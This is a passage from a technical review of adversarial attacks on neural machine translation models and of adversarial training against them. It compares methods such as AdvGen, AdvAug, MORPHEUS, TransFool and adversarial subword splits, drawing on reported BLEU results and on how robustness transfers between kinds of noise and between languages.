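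It is also unclear how much the result matters for models that don't use whole words. Without adversarial training, the subword LSTM had an RDchrF under CharSwap of 18.65 in Czech, 19.15 in German and 19.75 in French. Splitting words into pieces thus gave between half and three quarters of the improvement that CharSwap training gave the word-based model. The comparison is rough because the attack on subword models is less precise. Still, much of what CharSwap training repaired seems to be a weakness of word-based models, which were already uncommon by 2019.

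### Changing the reference as well

If the reference translation no longer fits, another solution is to change it. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* that requiring an attack to preserve meaning rules out too many useful examples.

In one example, a Chinese sentence has the reference translation "we resolutely support measures taken by our government in handling this incident". The attack replaces the Chinese word for "support" with the word for "oppose", and the method changes the reference to "we resolutely oppose measures ...". The new reference correctly translates the altered sentence, which has a different meaning from the original.

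To make such pairs, a language model that fills in blanks proposes a replacement for a phrase in the source. An alignment program finds the corresponding phrase in the reference, and a second language model, given both sentences, fills in a new phrase there. The method repeats these steps, each time choosing the source phrase whose replacement does the most damage, until it has replaced 20 percent of the phrases.

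Measuring the damage is harder without a fixed reference translation. Lai and colleagues translate the altered sentence into the target language, use a second model to translate it back, and compare the result with the altered sentence. If the match is much worse than it is for the original sentence, one of the two translations is probably wrong. But the second model may have made the error. When they replaced "huge" with "light" in a Chinese sentence, the first translation was good and only the translation back was poor.

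The method therefore adds a second round trip, which takes the translation of the altered sentence, translates it back into the source language, and then translates it into the target language again. If this trip preserves the sentence, the model that translates back is probably working properly, and the error in the first trip comes from the model under attack. The method keeps only the examples that fail the first trip and pass the second.

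Lai and colleagues trained transformers on these pairs and on their own version of CharSwap. The table gives BLEU scores. The noisy English-French test contains real text with typos, grammatical errors and mixed languages.

| Training | Chinese-English, clean | English-German, clean | English-French, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.72 | 27.94 | 35.02 |
| CharSwap | 42.53 | 27.54 | 35.59 |
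| Altered pairs | 43.48 | 28.37 | 36.36 |

CharSwap again barely reduced translation quality on clean text, this time with transformers and much more training data. It also helped little, gaining 0.57 BLEU on the noisy text, while its average effect on five kinds of word-level noise ranged from a loss of 0.98 to a gain of 0.49. Lai and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they may not have tuned CharSwap as carefully as its inventors would have.

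Training on the altered pairs raised all three scores, even though the attack could reverse a sentence's meaning. This fits the wrong-label explanation, since replacing words did no harm when the references changed with them. It also shows that an attack used in training doesn't have to preserve the original meaning, as long as the new reference is correct. Whether the reference is correct depends on the second language model, which can produce a wrong phrase and create a new wrong label.

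The evidence that wrong labels cause the harm is still indirect. Lai and colleagues' attack chooses fluent phrases that suit the context, while Michel and colleagues' unconstrained attack often produces nonsense, and this difference alone could explain why one helped and the other hurt. Neither paper reports the decisive comparison, which would train one model on the altered pairs and another on the same altered sentences with their original references.

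## What does training on word substitutions achieve?

Unconstrained word substitutions often make the reference translation wrong, so training on substitutions needs replacements that still make sense. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey of Google proposed AdvGen, a method for finding such replacements, in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*. Training with AdvGen raised BLEU on clean text by about two points, but its effect on robustness is harder to determine.

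### How AdvGen chooses a substitute

AdvGen alters a source sentence in three steps.

1. Pick a quarter of the tokens at random, with every position equally likely.
2. At each chosen position, use a language model that reads the words on both sides to list the ten most likely tokens. Remove the original token from the list.
3. Choose the listed token $w$ that maximises

$$\cos\bigl(e(w)-e(x_i),\ g_i\bigr)$$

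where $e$ gives a token's embedding, $x_i$ is the original token and $g_i$ is the gradient of the translation loss at that position.

Suppose AdvGen has picked "slow" in "the talks made slow progress", and the gradient at that word is (3, 4). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Move from "slow" | Product with gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "some" | (3, 1) | 13 | 0.82 |
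| "little" | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| "good" | (2, −1) | 2 | 0.18 |

AdvGen picks "little" because the move to that word points exactly along the gradient. Michel and colleagues' formula would pick "some", which is much further away. AdvGen changes all the chosen positions in parallel using the model's current parameters, so it is a one-shot attack made during training.

The language model keeps the search small, since AdvGen scores ten candidates per position instead of the full vocabulary of 46,000 Chinese subwords. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey also rely on it to preserve meaning, which is more doubtful. A language model measures whether a word fits the sentence, and "good" fits before "progress" as well as "slow" does. Their opening example has the same problem, since it changes "he" to "she" in a Chinese sentence about a disabled person, a change they call minor. The translation model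 translated the new sentence badly (it wrote "one of her handicapped people"), but a reference translation that kept "he" would also be wrong for that sentence.

### Attacking the decoder's input

The "doubly" in the title refers to a second attack, on the decoder. During ordinary training, the decoder receives the earlier tokens of the reference translation as context, so they are always right. In use, it receives its own earlier output instead, which is more likely to contain mistakes when a source word has been altered.

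AdvGen therefore replaces some of the tokens the decoder receives as context, but not the tokens the decoder has to predict. If the reference is "the talks made slow progress", the decoder might receive "the talks made good" and still have to predict "progress".

AdvGen alters the target in much the same way as the source, but it replaces up to half of the tokens and favours those connected to the altered source words. It identifies these connections from the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each target token draws on each source token. If three target words have total weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on the altered source words, and the rest have none, AdvGen samples them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Candidate replacements come from an equal mix of a target-side language model and the translation model's own predictions for the altered source, so they tend to include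 mistakes the model would make. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey call this step a defence, although it also chooses words that raise the loss.

For one sentence pair, the full loss is

$$L=-\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y\mid x',z')+L_{\text{src}}+L_{\text{tgt}}$$

where $x'$ is the altered source and $z'$ the altered decoder input. The first two terms have equal weight, which corresponds to a mixing weight of $\alpha=0.5$. The last two train the language models. These share their word embeddings with the translation model, so training them changes the translation model as well.

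Cheng, Jiang and Macherey report that AdvGen takes at most 20 percent more time, whereas Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's reimplementation took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. The lower figure probably covers only the search for substitutes, not the second training pass or the language models.

### Where the gain on clean text comes from

The experiments used transformers trained on 1.2 million Chinese-English and 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. Average BLEU on clean text rose from 42.75 to 44.98 across five Chinese-English test sets. For English-German, it rose from 27.30 to 28.34, and from 28.40 to 30.01 with a larger model.

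The next table separates the parts of the method. The scores are for clean Chinese-English validation text.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| With language models | 45.08 |
| With language models and source attack | 45.23 |
| With language models and target attack | 46.26 |
| With language models and both attacks | 46.95 |

Attacking only the source added 0.15 points to the score with language models, which could easily be chance. Attacking only the decoder's input added 1.18, and attacking both added 1.87. (The paper's text reports a drop of 1.87 from removing the target attack, but its table implies 1.72.) Most of the improvement therefore came from attacking the decoder's input, which an outside attacker cannot reach.

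The source attack was more useful when combined with the target attack, where it added 0.69 BLEU. But replacing half of the source tokens without the target attack lowered BLEU to 44.25, below ordinary training. Either wrong references or the loss of context could explain the drop. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey ran this comparison only on clean text, so we don't know which attack makes the model more robust to altered sentences.

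### Averaging two attacked sentences

A year later the same three researchers and Jacob Eisenstein published *AdvAug*, which builds on AdvGen. It makes two attacked versions of a sentence, also during training, and averages their embeddings position by position:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i)=\lambda\,e(x_i')+(1-\lambda)\,e(x_i'')$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random and usually falls between 0.3 and 0.7. If one version replaces "slow" with "little" and the other replaces it with "steady", the model trains on a point between "little" and "steady". It learns to make the same predictions there as for the clean sentence. As training goes on, the method drops more of the easy attacked examples and keeps the ones with the highest loss.

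AdvAug also uses mixup, a technique from image recognition that involves no attack. It averages pairs of unrelated, unaltered sentences and also averages their translations.

Average BLEU on the five Chinese-English test sets was 47.07, compared with 44.98 for AdvGen and 43.26 for ordinary training (this paper's ordinary model was slightly better than the earlier one). The gain over ordinary training was 2.27 points in English-German and up to 3.34 in English-French, and training took about 3.3 times as long. The averaging seems essential, because training on the two attacked versions separately did not improve on AdvGen.

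One result in the paper counts against the adversarial explanation. Training on clean sentences and mixup alone, with no attacked sentences, gave an average of 44.91, practically the same as AdvGen. Overfitting may be the reason. In the training curves, the ordinary Chinese-English model reached its best score after about 20,000 updates and then began to overfit, while the models with any of the paper's new losses kept their scores even after 100,000. A model that overfits this early would probably benefit from almost any kind of varied training data.

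### Results on altered sentences

Both papers test robustness by replacing 5, 10 or 15 percent of the words in the Chinese validation set with words that have similar embeddings. They make 100 versions of each sentence and keep the most natural one, as scored by a language model. The table gives BLEU scores against the original references, and its last column shows the fall from clean text to 15 percent replacement.

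| Training | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 | 8.88 |
| Shifted embeddings, source side | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 | 8.67 |
| Shifted embeddings, both sides | 45.75 | 44.04 | 41.25 | 38.78 | 6.97 |
| Stability training | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 | 7.32 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 | 7.06 |
| AdvAug | 49.26 | 47.53 | 44.71 | 41.76 | 7.50 |

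At 15 percent noise, AdvGen scored 4.18 points higher than ordinary training. It was already 2.36 points ahead on clean text, so only 1.82 points of the lead come from losing less to the noise. Stability training, the 2018 method of Cheng and colleagues, chooses its replacements without gradients, yet it lost only 0.26 points more to the noise than AdvGen did. AdvAug had the best score at every noise level, but it fell further than AdvGen at the highest one, so its advantage over AdvGen there comes mostly from better translation in general.

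AdvGen does better on a second measurement. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey also used BLEU to compare each model's translation of the noisy text with its own translation of the clean text. At 15 percent noise, the ordinary model scored 52.50, stability training 56.11 and AdvGen 60.70. AdvGen's translations therefore changed less when the source changed, which is the aim of the method. In one example, when a Chinese word for "close" was replaced with a synonym, the ordinary model stopped naming China and Russia and wrote "the two countries", while the AdvGen model kept both names.

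However, none of this noise was chosen to cause errors in a model, so the tests don't show how AdvGen or AdvAug would perform against a deliberate attacker.

### Robustness or data augmentation?

Data augmentation adds altered or artificial examples to the training data so that a model sees more variety. If adversarial training on words works mainly this way, kinds of augmentation that need less computation should work about as well. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey compared AdvGen with several of them on clean Chinese-English text. The results below are averages over the five test sets.

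| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.75 |
| Word dropout | 43.57 |
| Random replacement in source and target | 43.87 |
| Stability training | 43.95 |
| Back-translation | 44.87 |
| AdvGen | 44.98 |
| AdvGen and back-translation | 46.55 |

Random replacement achieved half of AdvGen's gain, and back-translation achieved nearly all of it. Back-translation uses a second model to translate extra text in the target language, here 1.2 million English sentences, into the source language to make new training pairs. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey write that AdvGen outperforms back-translation, but back-translation scored higher on three of the five test sets. AdvGen, however, needs no extra text. Combining the two gained 3.80 points, close to the sum of their separate gains, so they probably help in different ways.

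Random replacement also works well on altered text. Takase and Kiyono replaced 10 percent of the source words in English-German test sets with random words from the vocabulary. A large transformer with ordinary training scored 17.80 BLEU. Training on embeddings shifted along the gradient raised that only to 18.08, while training on randomly chosen words raised it to 18.93. Sampling replacements with similar embeddings raised it to 23.13, by far the largest gain from any single method. Oddly, similar words prepared the model better than the random words used in the test, and the paper does not explain why.

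The gradient method did better in their experiment with only 160,000 training pairs, scoring 36.09 on clean text, compared with 35.64 for the best simple method after the same number of updates. But each of its updates took at least twice as long, and when the simple methods had twice as many updates, the best combination of them scored 36.22. Takase and Kiyono did not test AdvGen, which replaces whole words, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

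*Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* has a more direct control, which replaces and deletes words at the same rates as the full method but chooses each word's nearest neighbour as its replacement, without attacking the embeddings. Both versions prepare their examples before the final phase of training. The table gives the share of clean BLEU that each model lost in translation into English when 30 percent of the test tokens were replaced.

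| Training | Chinese | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| Extra clean text | 21% | 44% | 49% |
| Replacement without attack | 15% | 40% | 46% |
| Replacement with attack | 12% | 37% | 45% |

Replacing words without the attack provided more than half of the protection in every language. The attack added further protection, even on a test that favoured the control because both used nearest neighbours. This advantage almost disappeared in German and French when the researchers scored translations with COMET, a neural measure that agrees better with human judgement than BLEU does.

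Given these comparisons, data augmentation probably explains most of the gains on clean text. Choosing words with gradients may add a modest benefit, but the comparisons cannot establish how large that benefit is against an attacker.

### Learning to attack by trial and error

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning. The agent goes through a sentence from left to right and either keeps each token or replaces it with one of up to 12 close neighbours. A discriminator, trained alongside the agent, checks whether the altered source still matches the reference. The agent receives a reward at each step for passing this check, and a final reward that grows with the relative fall in BLEU. If every sentence in the batch fails the check, the episode ends with a penalty.

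Training an agent took about 30 hours on one graphics card. The trained agent can attack new sentences without gradients or reference translations. In one attack, it replaced a suffix in the Chinese word for "perpetrator" with another of the same meaning, and the translation changed from "the persons involved in the case" to "the victim".

Fine-tuning the Chinese-English model on attacks the agent had prepared beforehand raised BLEU on attacked test sentences from 35.48 to 40.31, recovering 56 percent of the BLEU lost to the attacks. BLEU on clean sentences fell from 44.06 to 43.60.

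The test used the same agent as the training, and nobody trained a new agent against the retrained model. The model may therefore have adapted to this agent's patterns, such as its bias toward names, numbers and suffixes. The paper also reports an improvement from 11.27 to 11.73 on Chinese talks from a different source and presents it as a sign of overall robustness. A gain of half a point is weak evidence when the translations are this poor, and the paper does not compare the result with continued training on random replacements.

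### Changing word endings

Another way to keep the meaning is to change only a word's inflection, such as its tense or number. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) introduced an attack that does this, called MORPHEUS, in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. They were concerned that systems trained only on standard English may serve second-language and dialect speakers badly.

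MORPHEUS tries the other inflected forms of each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence and keeps the one that harms the translation most. Most words have fewer than five forms, so the attack can run the model on every option and needs no gradients. On English-French news, it lowered a large transformer's BLEU from 43.16 to 20.57, while random inflections lowered it to 30.41. In one sentence about an air strike in Syria, MORPHEUS changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News", and the model's translation was about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo.

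Human raters judged that a person could have written about 95 percent of a sample of altered sentences. But the alterations sometimes change the meaning. French also marks tense and number, so a faithful translation of "strikes" would differ from a reference written for "struck". Some of the measured damage must come from such mismatches.

Running the MORPHEUS attack on the whole training set would have taken too long, so Tan and colleagues counted how often each type of inflection appeared in successful attacks. They then made four copies of each training sentence, inflected at random according to those frequencies, and fine-tuned the model on the copies and the originals. Finally, they ran MORPHEUS again on the fine-tuned model.

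| Model | Clean | Original attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.16 | 20.57 | – |
| After 1 epoch | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
| After 4 epochs | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |

This is the only one of these studies that tests the retrained model against new attacks made specifically for it, and the result is encouraging. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the new attacks did only slightly more damage than the old ones. They reduced the model's clean BLEU by 21 percent, compared with 52 percent before fine-tuning. (The paper reports the earlier loss as 56 percent, which does not match its own scores.) After four epochs, the gap between the old and new attacks had widened a little, so longer training may have fitted the model to the old ones.

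Training on word substitutions lowered BLEU on clean data by 3.32 points after one epoch and 2.56 after four, although the abstract claims that clean performance did not suffer. Part of the reason may be that the training data contained four altered copies for every original, which amounts to a mixing weight of about 0.8, well above AdvGen's 0.5.

The training data was also close to ordinary augmentation. Each word's form was sampled at random using frequencies from MORPHEUS, and no attack searched for the worst version of any training sentence. The best evidence that training on word changes protects against a fresh attack thus comes from a method that hardly used attacks in training. This evidence covers only inflections. A word has only a handful of these, so random sampling can cover many of them, whereas substitutions from a whole vocabulary offer far more alternatives.

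### Later evidence

*Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) gives some support to the idea that training on word changes teaches a model more than a list of substitutions. It studies multilingual models and attacks only one translation direction in training, such as French to English. Training on word-level attacks improved the handling of word-level noise, and the improvement tended to carry over to directions that were not attacked. It carried over more readily than robustness to character-level noise did. Memorised French substitutions could not help a model with another source language, but a general regularising effect would produce the same pattern.

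Training on word substitutions may also have less left to repair, because the attacks in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* had limited success. The paper suggests that character-level attacks did the most damage because misspelt text falls outside the models' training data. Real words in unusual places are much closer to what a large training set contains, so the two-point gains that AdvGen brought to a model with 1.2 million sentence pairs are a poor guide to what it would add today.

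## Does robustness to one kind of attack extend to others?

Most of the tests so far used roughly the kind of edit the defended model had trained on. Where the edits differed, training on single-letter edits did little to protect against shuffled words, and training on unconstrained word substitutions left a model slightly more vulnerable to misspellings. A fuller answer requires training models on each kind of edit and testing all of them on every kind.

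### Crossing character and word noise

Leiyu Pan, Supryadi and Deyi Xiong ran such an experiment in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* They call their noise a black-box attack, but it is random, and they added it to the training text before training began. The experiment therefore measures how well training on one kind of error prepares a model for another, without an attacker who looks for a particular model's weak points.

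The model was a transformer trained on TED talks to translate English into French, Japanese, Arabic and German. In training, only the English side of the English-French pairs contained noise, which altered about 10 percent of the words in a sentence. Character noise inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters. Word noise did the same to whole words, taking new words from those with similar embeddings. Combined noise used all eight operations. The test noise used the same operations at the same rate.

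These are the BLEU scores for English to French.

| Training | Clean | Character noise | Word noise | Combined noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 43.1 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 29.2 |
| Character noise | 42.1 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 34.4 |
| Word noise | 41.6 | 30.5 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Combined noise | 42.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 | 36.2 |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own kind of noise. Character training recovered 72 percent of the BLEU that the ordinary model lost to character noise, but only 3 percent of what it lost to word noise. Word training recovered 39 percent of the loss from word noise and 17 percent of the loss from character noise. The 39 percent may be close to the best possible, since training cannot restore the information lost when a word is deleted.

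The transfer was larger in the two experiments where Pan and colleagues added noise to French text and translated it into English. Training on character noise raised scores on word noise by 2.7 and 3.4 points, and training on word noise raised scores on character noise by 3.9 and 5.6 points. In all three experiments, training on word noise helped more with character noise than training on character noise helped with word noise.

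The paper attributes the transfer to similar operations, since both kinds of noise insert, delete, replace and swap. That doesn't explain why training on word noise helps with typos more than the reverse, but the tokeniser might. A subword tokeniser splits a misspelt word into unfamiliar pieces, so the model receives a few wrong tokens, much as it does when a wrong word is inserted. Training on word noise teaches the model to handle wrong tokens, while training on typos teaches it to read misspellings, which doesn't help when a correctly spelt word doesn't belong in the sentence.

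Combined training came within 1.4 points of the specialist on character noise and within 0.1 on word noise. Training on all known kinds of random noise is therefore a simple way to handle them, but it gives less assurance against attacks left out of training.

### Languages without noise in training

The same models also improved on language pairs that had no noise in training. With noise only in the English-French pairs, character training raised English-German BLEU on character noise from 16.6 to 22.2. This is not very surprising, because English was the source language for both.

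The French-to-English experiments are a harder test because the other source languages had no noise. The table shows how much BLEU the ordinary model lost to each kind of noise, and how much of that it regained from training on the same kind of noise in French.

| Source language | Lost to character noise | Regained | Lost to word noise | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 14.5 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 2.9 |
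| Italian | 13.4 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| German | 12.7 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Arabic | 9.1 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Japanese | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that robustness to character noise transfers more easily between related languages, while robustness to word noise transfers more easily between distant ones. They report the same pattern on news text. But character noise hardly damaged the Chinese and Japanese translations, so there was little to regain. Arabic is the only distant language here with similar losses from both kinds of noise, and its two gains differ by half a point.

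The evidence that robustness transfers is stronger than the evidence for this pattern. The transfer seems to take place in the encoder. When the researchers gave each source language its own encoder, training on French character noise changed the Spanish, Italian and German scores by at most 0.3 points. A shared encoder must therefore learn something more general than a list of French misspellings. Shared letters and word pieces could explain the gain in Spanish, but probably not the gain in Arabic.

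Still, the gains are small compared with those in French. In the experiment with related languages, character training added 13.7 points on French typos but only 3.5 on Spanish typos. Word training added 3.9 points on French typos, so changing the language reduced the benefit about as much as changing the kind of noise.

### Training on hostile subword splits

Park and colleagues obtained a much larger transfer, from unusual splits of correctly spelt words to typos.

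Adversarial subword regularisation builds on subword regularisation, a 2018 technique that varies how a word is split from one epoch to the next. "Lovely" might be "love" and "ly" in one epoch and "lo", "ve" and "ly" in another. The older technique samples the splits from a language model of subwords, so it favours common pieces, whereas a typo tends to produce uncommon ones.

Park and colleagues instead choose the splits with gradients, using the averaged embeddings described earlier. At each training step, they select each word with a probability of a quarter or a third and give it whichever of up to nine possible splits has the highest estimated loss. They do this to both the source and the target, and train only on the altered sentences (a mixing weight of 1). Training only on altered sentences is safer here than with word substitutions because most words keep their usual split, and every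 split spells the same sentence, so the reference is always correct.

For the tests, they deleted, replaced or inserted letters at random in a growing share of the words. These are the French-English BLEU scores.

| Training | No typos | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.9 | 30.7 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Random splits | 38.1 | 33.2 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
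| Adversarial splits | 38.5 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 21.8 |

Random splits gave more than half of the gain (2.5 of 4.1 points) when a tenth of the words had typos, but less than a third (3.3 of 10.4) when half of them did. Choosing the splits with gradients therefore seems to matter most when the text has many typos. The trend is the same for English to French.

The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the gradients, because the random splits follow the language model's preferences and so are also more ordinary than the adversarial ones. Picking at random from the same nine candidates would be a better control, but Park and colleagues don't report that experiment. They cite the 2018 work as evidence that choosing splits with equal probability lowers translation quality.

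The gains extended to real text. On two sets of Reddit posts in each translation direction, training on adversarial splits beat ordinary training by 1.3 to 2.6 points, although it beat training on random splits by at most 0.9 and once did slightly worse. Karpukhin and colleagues' random typos had made no clear difference on such posts. One possible reason is that the tokeniser also splits slang and new names into odd pieces, even when they are spelt correctly.

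This suggests that transfer is easier to predict from how attacks change the model's input than from whether they target characters or words. A typo and an unusual split have much the same effect on a subword model's input, breaking a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, so training on one can prepare the model for the other.

### Why protection can be specific to one attack

A theoretical reason why protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others comes from image recognition. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in some cases no model can resist two kinds of attack at once.

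Their proof uses a simple task in which a classifier predicts a label, +1 or −1, from one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the proof, suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 or −0.03 when it is −1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9 percent of the time.

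One attacker may change every feature, but by no more than 0.06 each. This is too little to flip the strong feature, but it moves the average sum from 300 to −300. The other attacker may change any features, as long as the changes add up to no more than 2. This is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it hardly affects the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, while one that relies on the sum resists only the second.

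No classifier avoids this problem. Suppose a classifier receives an example in which the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones average −0.03. This could be a +1 example after many small changes or a −1 example after one large change. The two look the same, so either label is wrong in one case. The classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50 percent, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such attacks mutually exclusive, and prove nearly the same result for small pixel changes combined with image rotations and shifts.

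On real images, the conflict was much milder. Networks trained against several attacks usually made 5 to 10 percent more errors on each attack than networks trained against that attack alone.

### What carries over to text

Different attacks on translation models damage different information. A typo corrupts a word's spelling but leaves its neighbours intact, while a substituted word is spelt correctly but has the wrong meaning. A defence that makes a model rely more on one kind of information may therefore expose it to attacks on that information. In the clearest example from text, training on words with shuffled letters made Belinkov and Bisk's model worse at handling keyboard typos, apparently because it had learned to ignore letter order.

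The impossibility result does not carry over to translation. It depends on shifting thousands of numerical features slightly, and letters and words can't change slightly. It also concerns a task built so that each attack can completely reverse one source of information. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such tasks are much simpler than real data. In translation, models trained on mixtures of random noise did nearly as well as those trained on a single kind, so robustness to one of these kinds of noise does not rule out robustness to the others.

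Word noise can also change the meaning of the source sentence and make its reference translation wrong, a problem that does not arise when pictures are slightly altered or rotated. Some of the drop in BLEU is then not the model's fault, so robustness will seem to transfer badly to word noise whatever the model has learned.

Tramèr and Boneh's scoring method applies to text. They distinguish the average error over several attacks from the error against an attacker who picks the worst attack for each input, and consider the latter more appropriate for security. Suppose typos lower one sentence's score to 10 and leave another's at 40, while word changes do the reverse. The average score is 25 under either attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them can lower both sentences to 10. Pan and colleagues' table reports each kind of noise separately, so its figures could overstate a model's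 robustness to such an attacker.

An attacker can also combine attacks on a single input. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for simple linear classifiers, mixing pixel noise with a rotation can do more damage than either alone, and they found the same in experiments on neural networks. In text, an attacker could misspell one word and replace another. When Pan and colleagues mixed two kinds of noise at random, every score was within a point of the average of the scores for each kind alone, so the mixing did little extra harm. Whether a deliberate attacker could find worse combinations remains untested.

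### Testing a defence with a new attack

Adversarial training changes which edits do the most damage, so a test needs attacks computed against the model after training. In the earlier "Haus" example, reusing "Hazs" would make the defence look successful, but an attacker who searched again would find "Haks" at once.

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* has this weakness because it reused its old agent. Park's and Pan's tests measure robustness to accidental errors, and they avoid the weakness only in the sense that random noise doesn't target any model.

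Ebrahimi and colleagues computed new attacks against their defended model, but only with the one-shot method, which can fail when a model's gradients are misleading. Tramèr and Boneh found an example of such gradients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained a network on three kinds of gradient-based attack, and it seemed to resist them all, but attacks that didn't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52 percent. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting their attacks from several random points, which could have lowered some of the accuracies further.

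Tan and colleagues' renewed attack, which needs no gradients, comes closest to the test needed, but it changes only inflections, so it doesn't show what a less restricted attacker could do.

### Newer attacks, still on undefended models

Stronger attacks on translation models appeared in 2023, and they would make good tests of a defence. *TransFool* searches for an altered sentence by minimising

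$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sim}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term falls as the correct translation becomes less likely. The second penalises tokens that differ in meaning from the originals, and the third penalises sentences that are unlikely under a language model. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the similarity term, not the mixing weight. The attack moves all the embeddings a small step along the gradient, replaces each with the nearest real token, and checks the translation. It repeats these steps until BLEU falls to 40 percent of its original value or less, or for at most 500 iterations. Most embeddings map back to their original tokens, and a few map to different ones.

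The same research group published a faster method in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023). The attack gives every position in the sentence a probability distribution over the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities by gradient for 100 steps. It then draws 100 sentences from them and keeps the one with the worst translation.

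Both papers tested their attacks on Marian, a family of transformers for single language pairs, and mBART50, a multilingual model. They count an attack as successful if it cuts a sentence's BLEU score by more than half. *TransFool* succeeded on 57 to 74 percent of sentences in its main experiments, and the relaxed method on 65 to 73 percent. Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack succeeded on 27 to 39 percent.

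In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev attacked the same two types of model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that translations changed roughly in proportion to changes in the source. They didn't try either of the newer attacks, which may explain some of the disagreement. The language pair probably doesn't explain it, because they worked mainly on English to Russian, where *TransFool* succeeded on 62 to 76 percent of sentences.

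The definition of success probably explains more, because BLEU is easy to halve. A twenty-word translation that matches its reference except for three scattered words scores only 54. *TransFool* alters 8 to 14 percent of the tokens, so even a faithful translation of the altered sentence can lose a large part of its score. In one of its examples, the attack changes "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence about the state most eager to run an experiment. The French output correctly names Quebec but drops the words "the most eager". BLEU penalises both changes, though only the omission is an error.

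Some of the damage is real. Human raters compared *TransFool*'s altered sentences with two French translations and scored the model's output lower than the original reference. But in Burnyshev and colleagues' results, the amount of damage depends heavily on the measure. After their strongest attack, which scrambled letters and words at random, the translation was 0.25 less similar to its original version than the source was to its own, on a chrF scale of 0 to 1. On two measures meant to capture meaning, the gap was 0.06 and −0.01.

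The results on transfer between models also need careful interpretation. Nearest-neighbour attacks computed against Marian succeeded on 34 percent of English-French sentences when *TransFool* tested them on mBART50, slightly more than the 31 percent for attacks computed against mBART50 itself. The models may share weaknesses, or some edits may have made the reference translation wrong, in which case every model would appear to fail on them. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that its own attack transferred moderately well and that the most damaging examples transferred best, which fits either explanation.

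*TransFool*, the relaxed method and Burnyshev's comparison report success rates only against models that were not adversarially trained, so they provide no evidence about whether adversarial training would stop these attacks.

Testing this would not take much computing time. On one A100 graphics card, *TransFool* needs about 26 seconds per sentence and the relaxed method about 8, so attacking a test set of 1,100 sentences would take about eight hours with *TransFool* and a little over two with the relaxed method. Both are too slow to generate examples during training, because attacking all 235,000 French-English training pairs once would take some ten weeks with *TransFool* and three with the relaxed method.

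## What does adversarial training cost in clean translation quality?

In the results so far, the effect of adversarial training on clean-text BLEU ranges from a loss of 3.3 points, after one epoch of Tan and colleagues' training on altered inflections, to a gain of 3.8 with *AdvAug*. Many of the other changes are smaller than one point, and some of those are probably due to chance.

### How large a difference counts?

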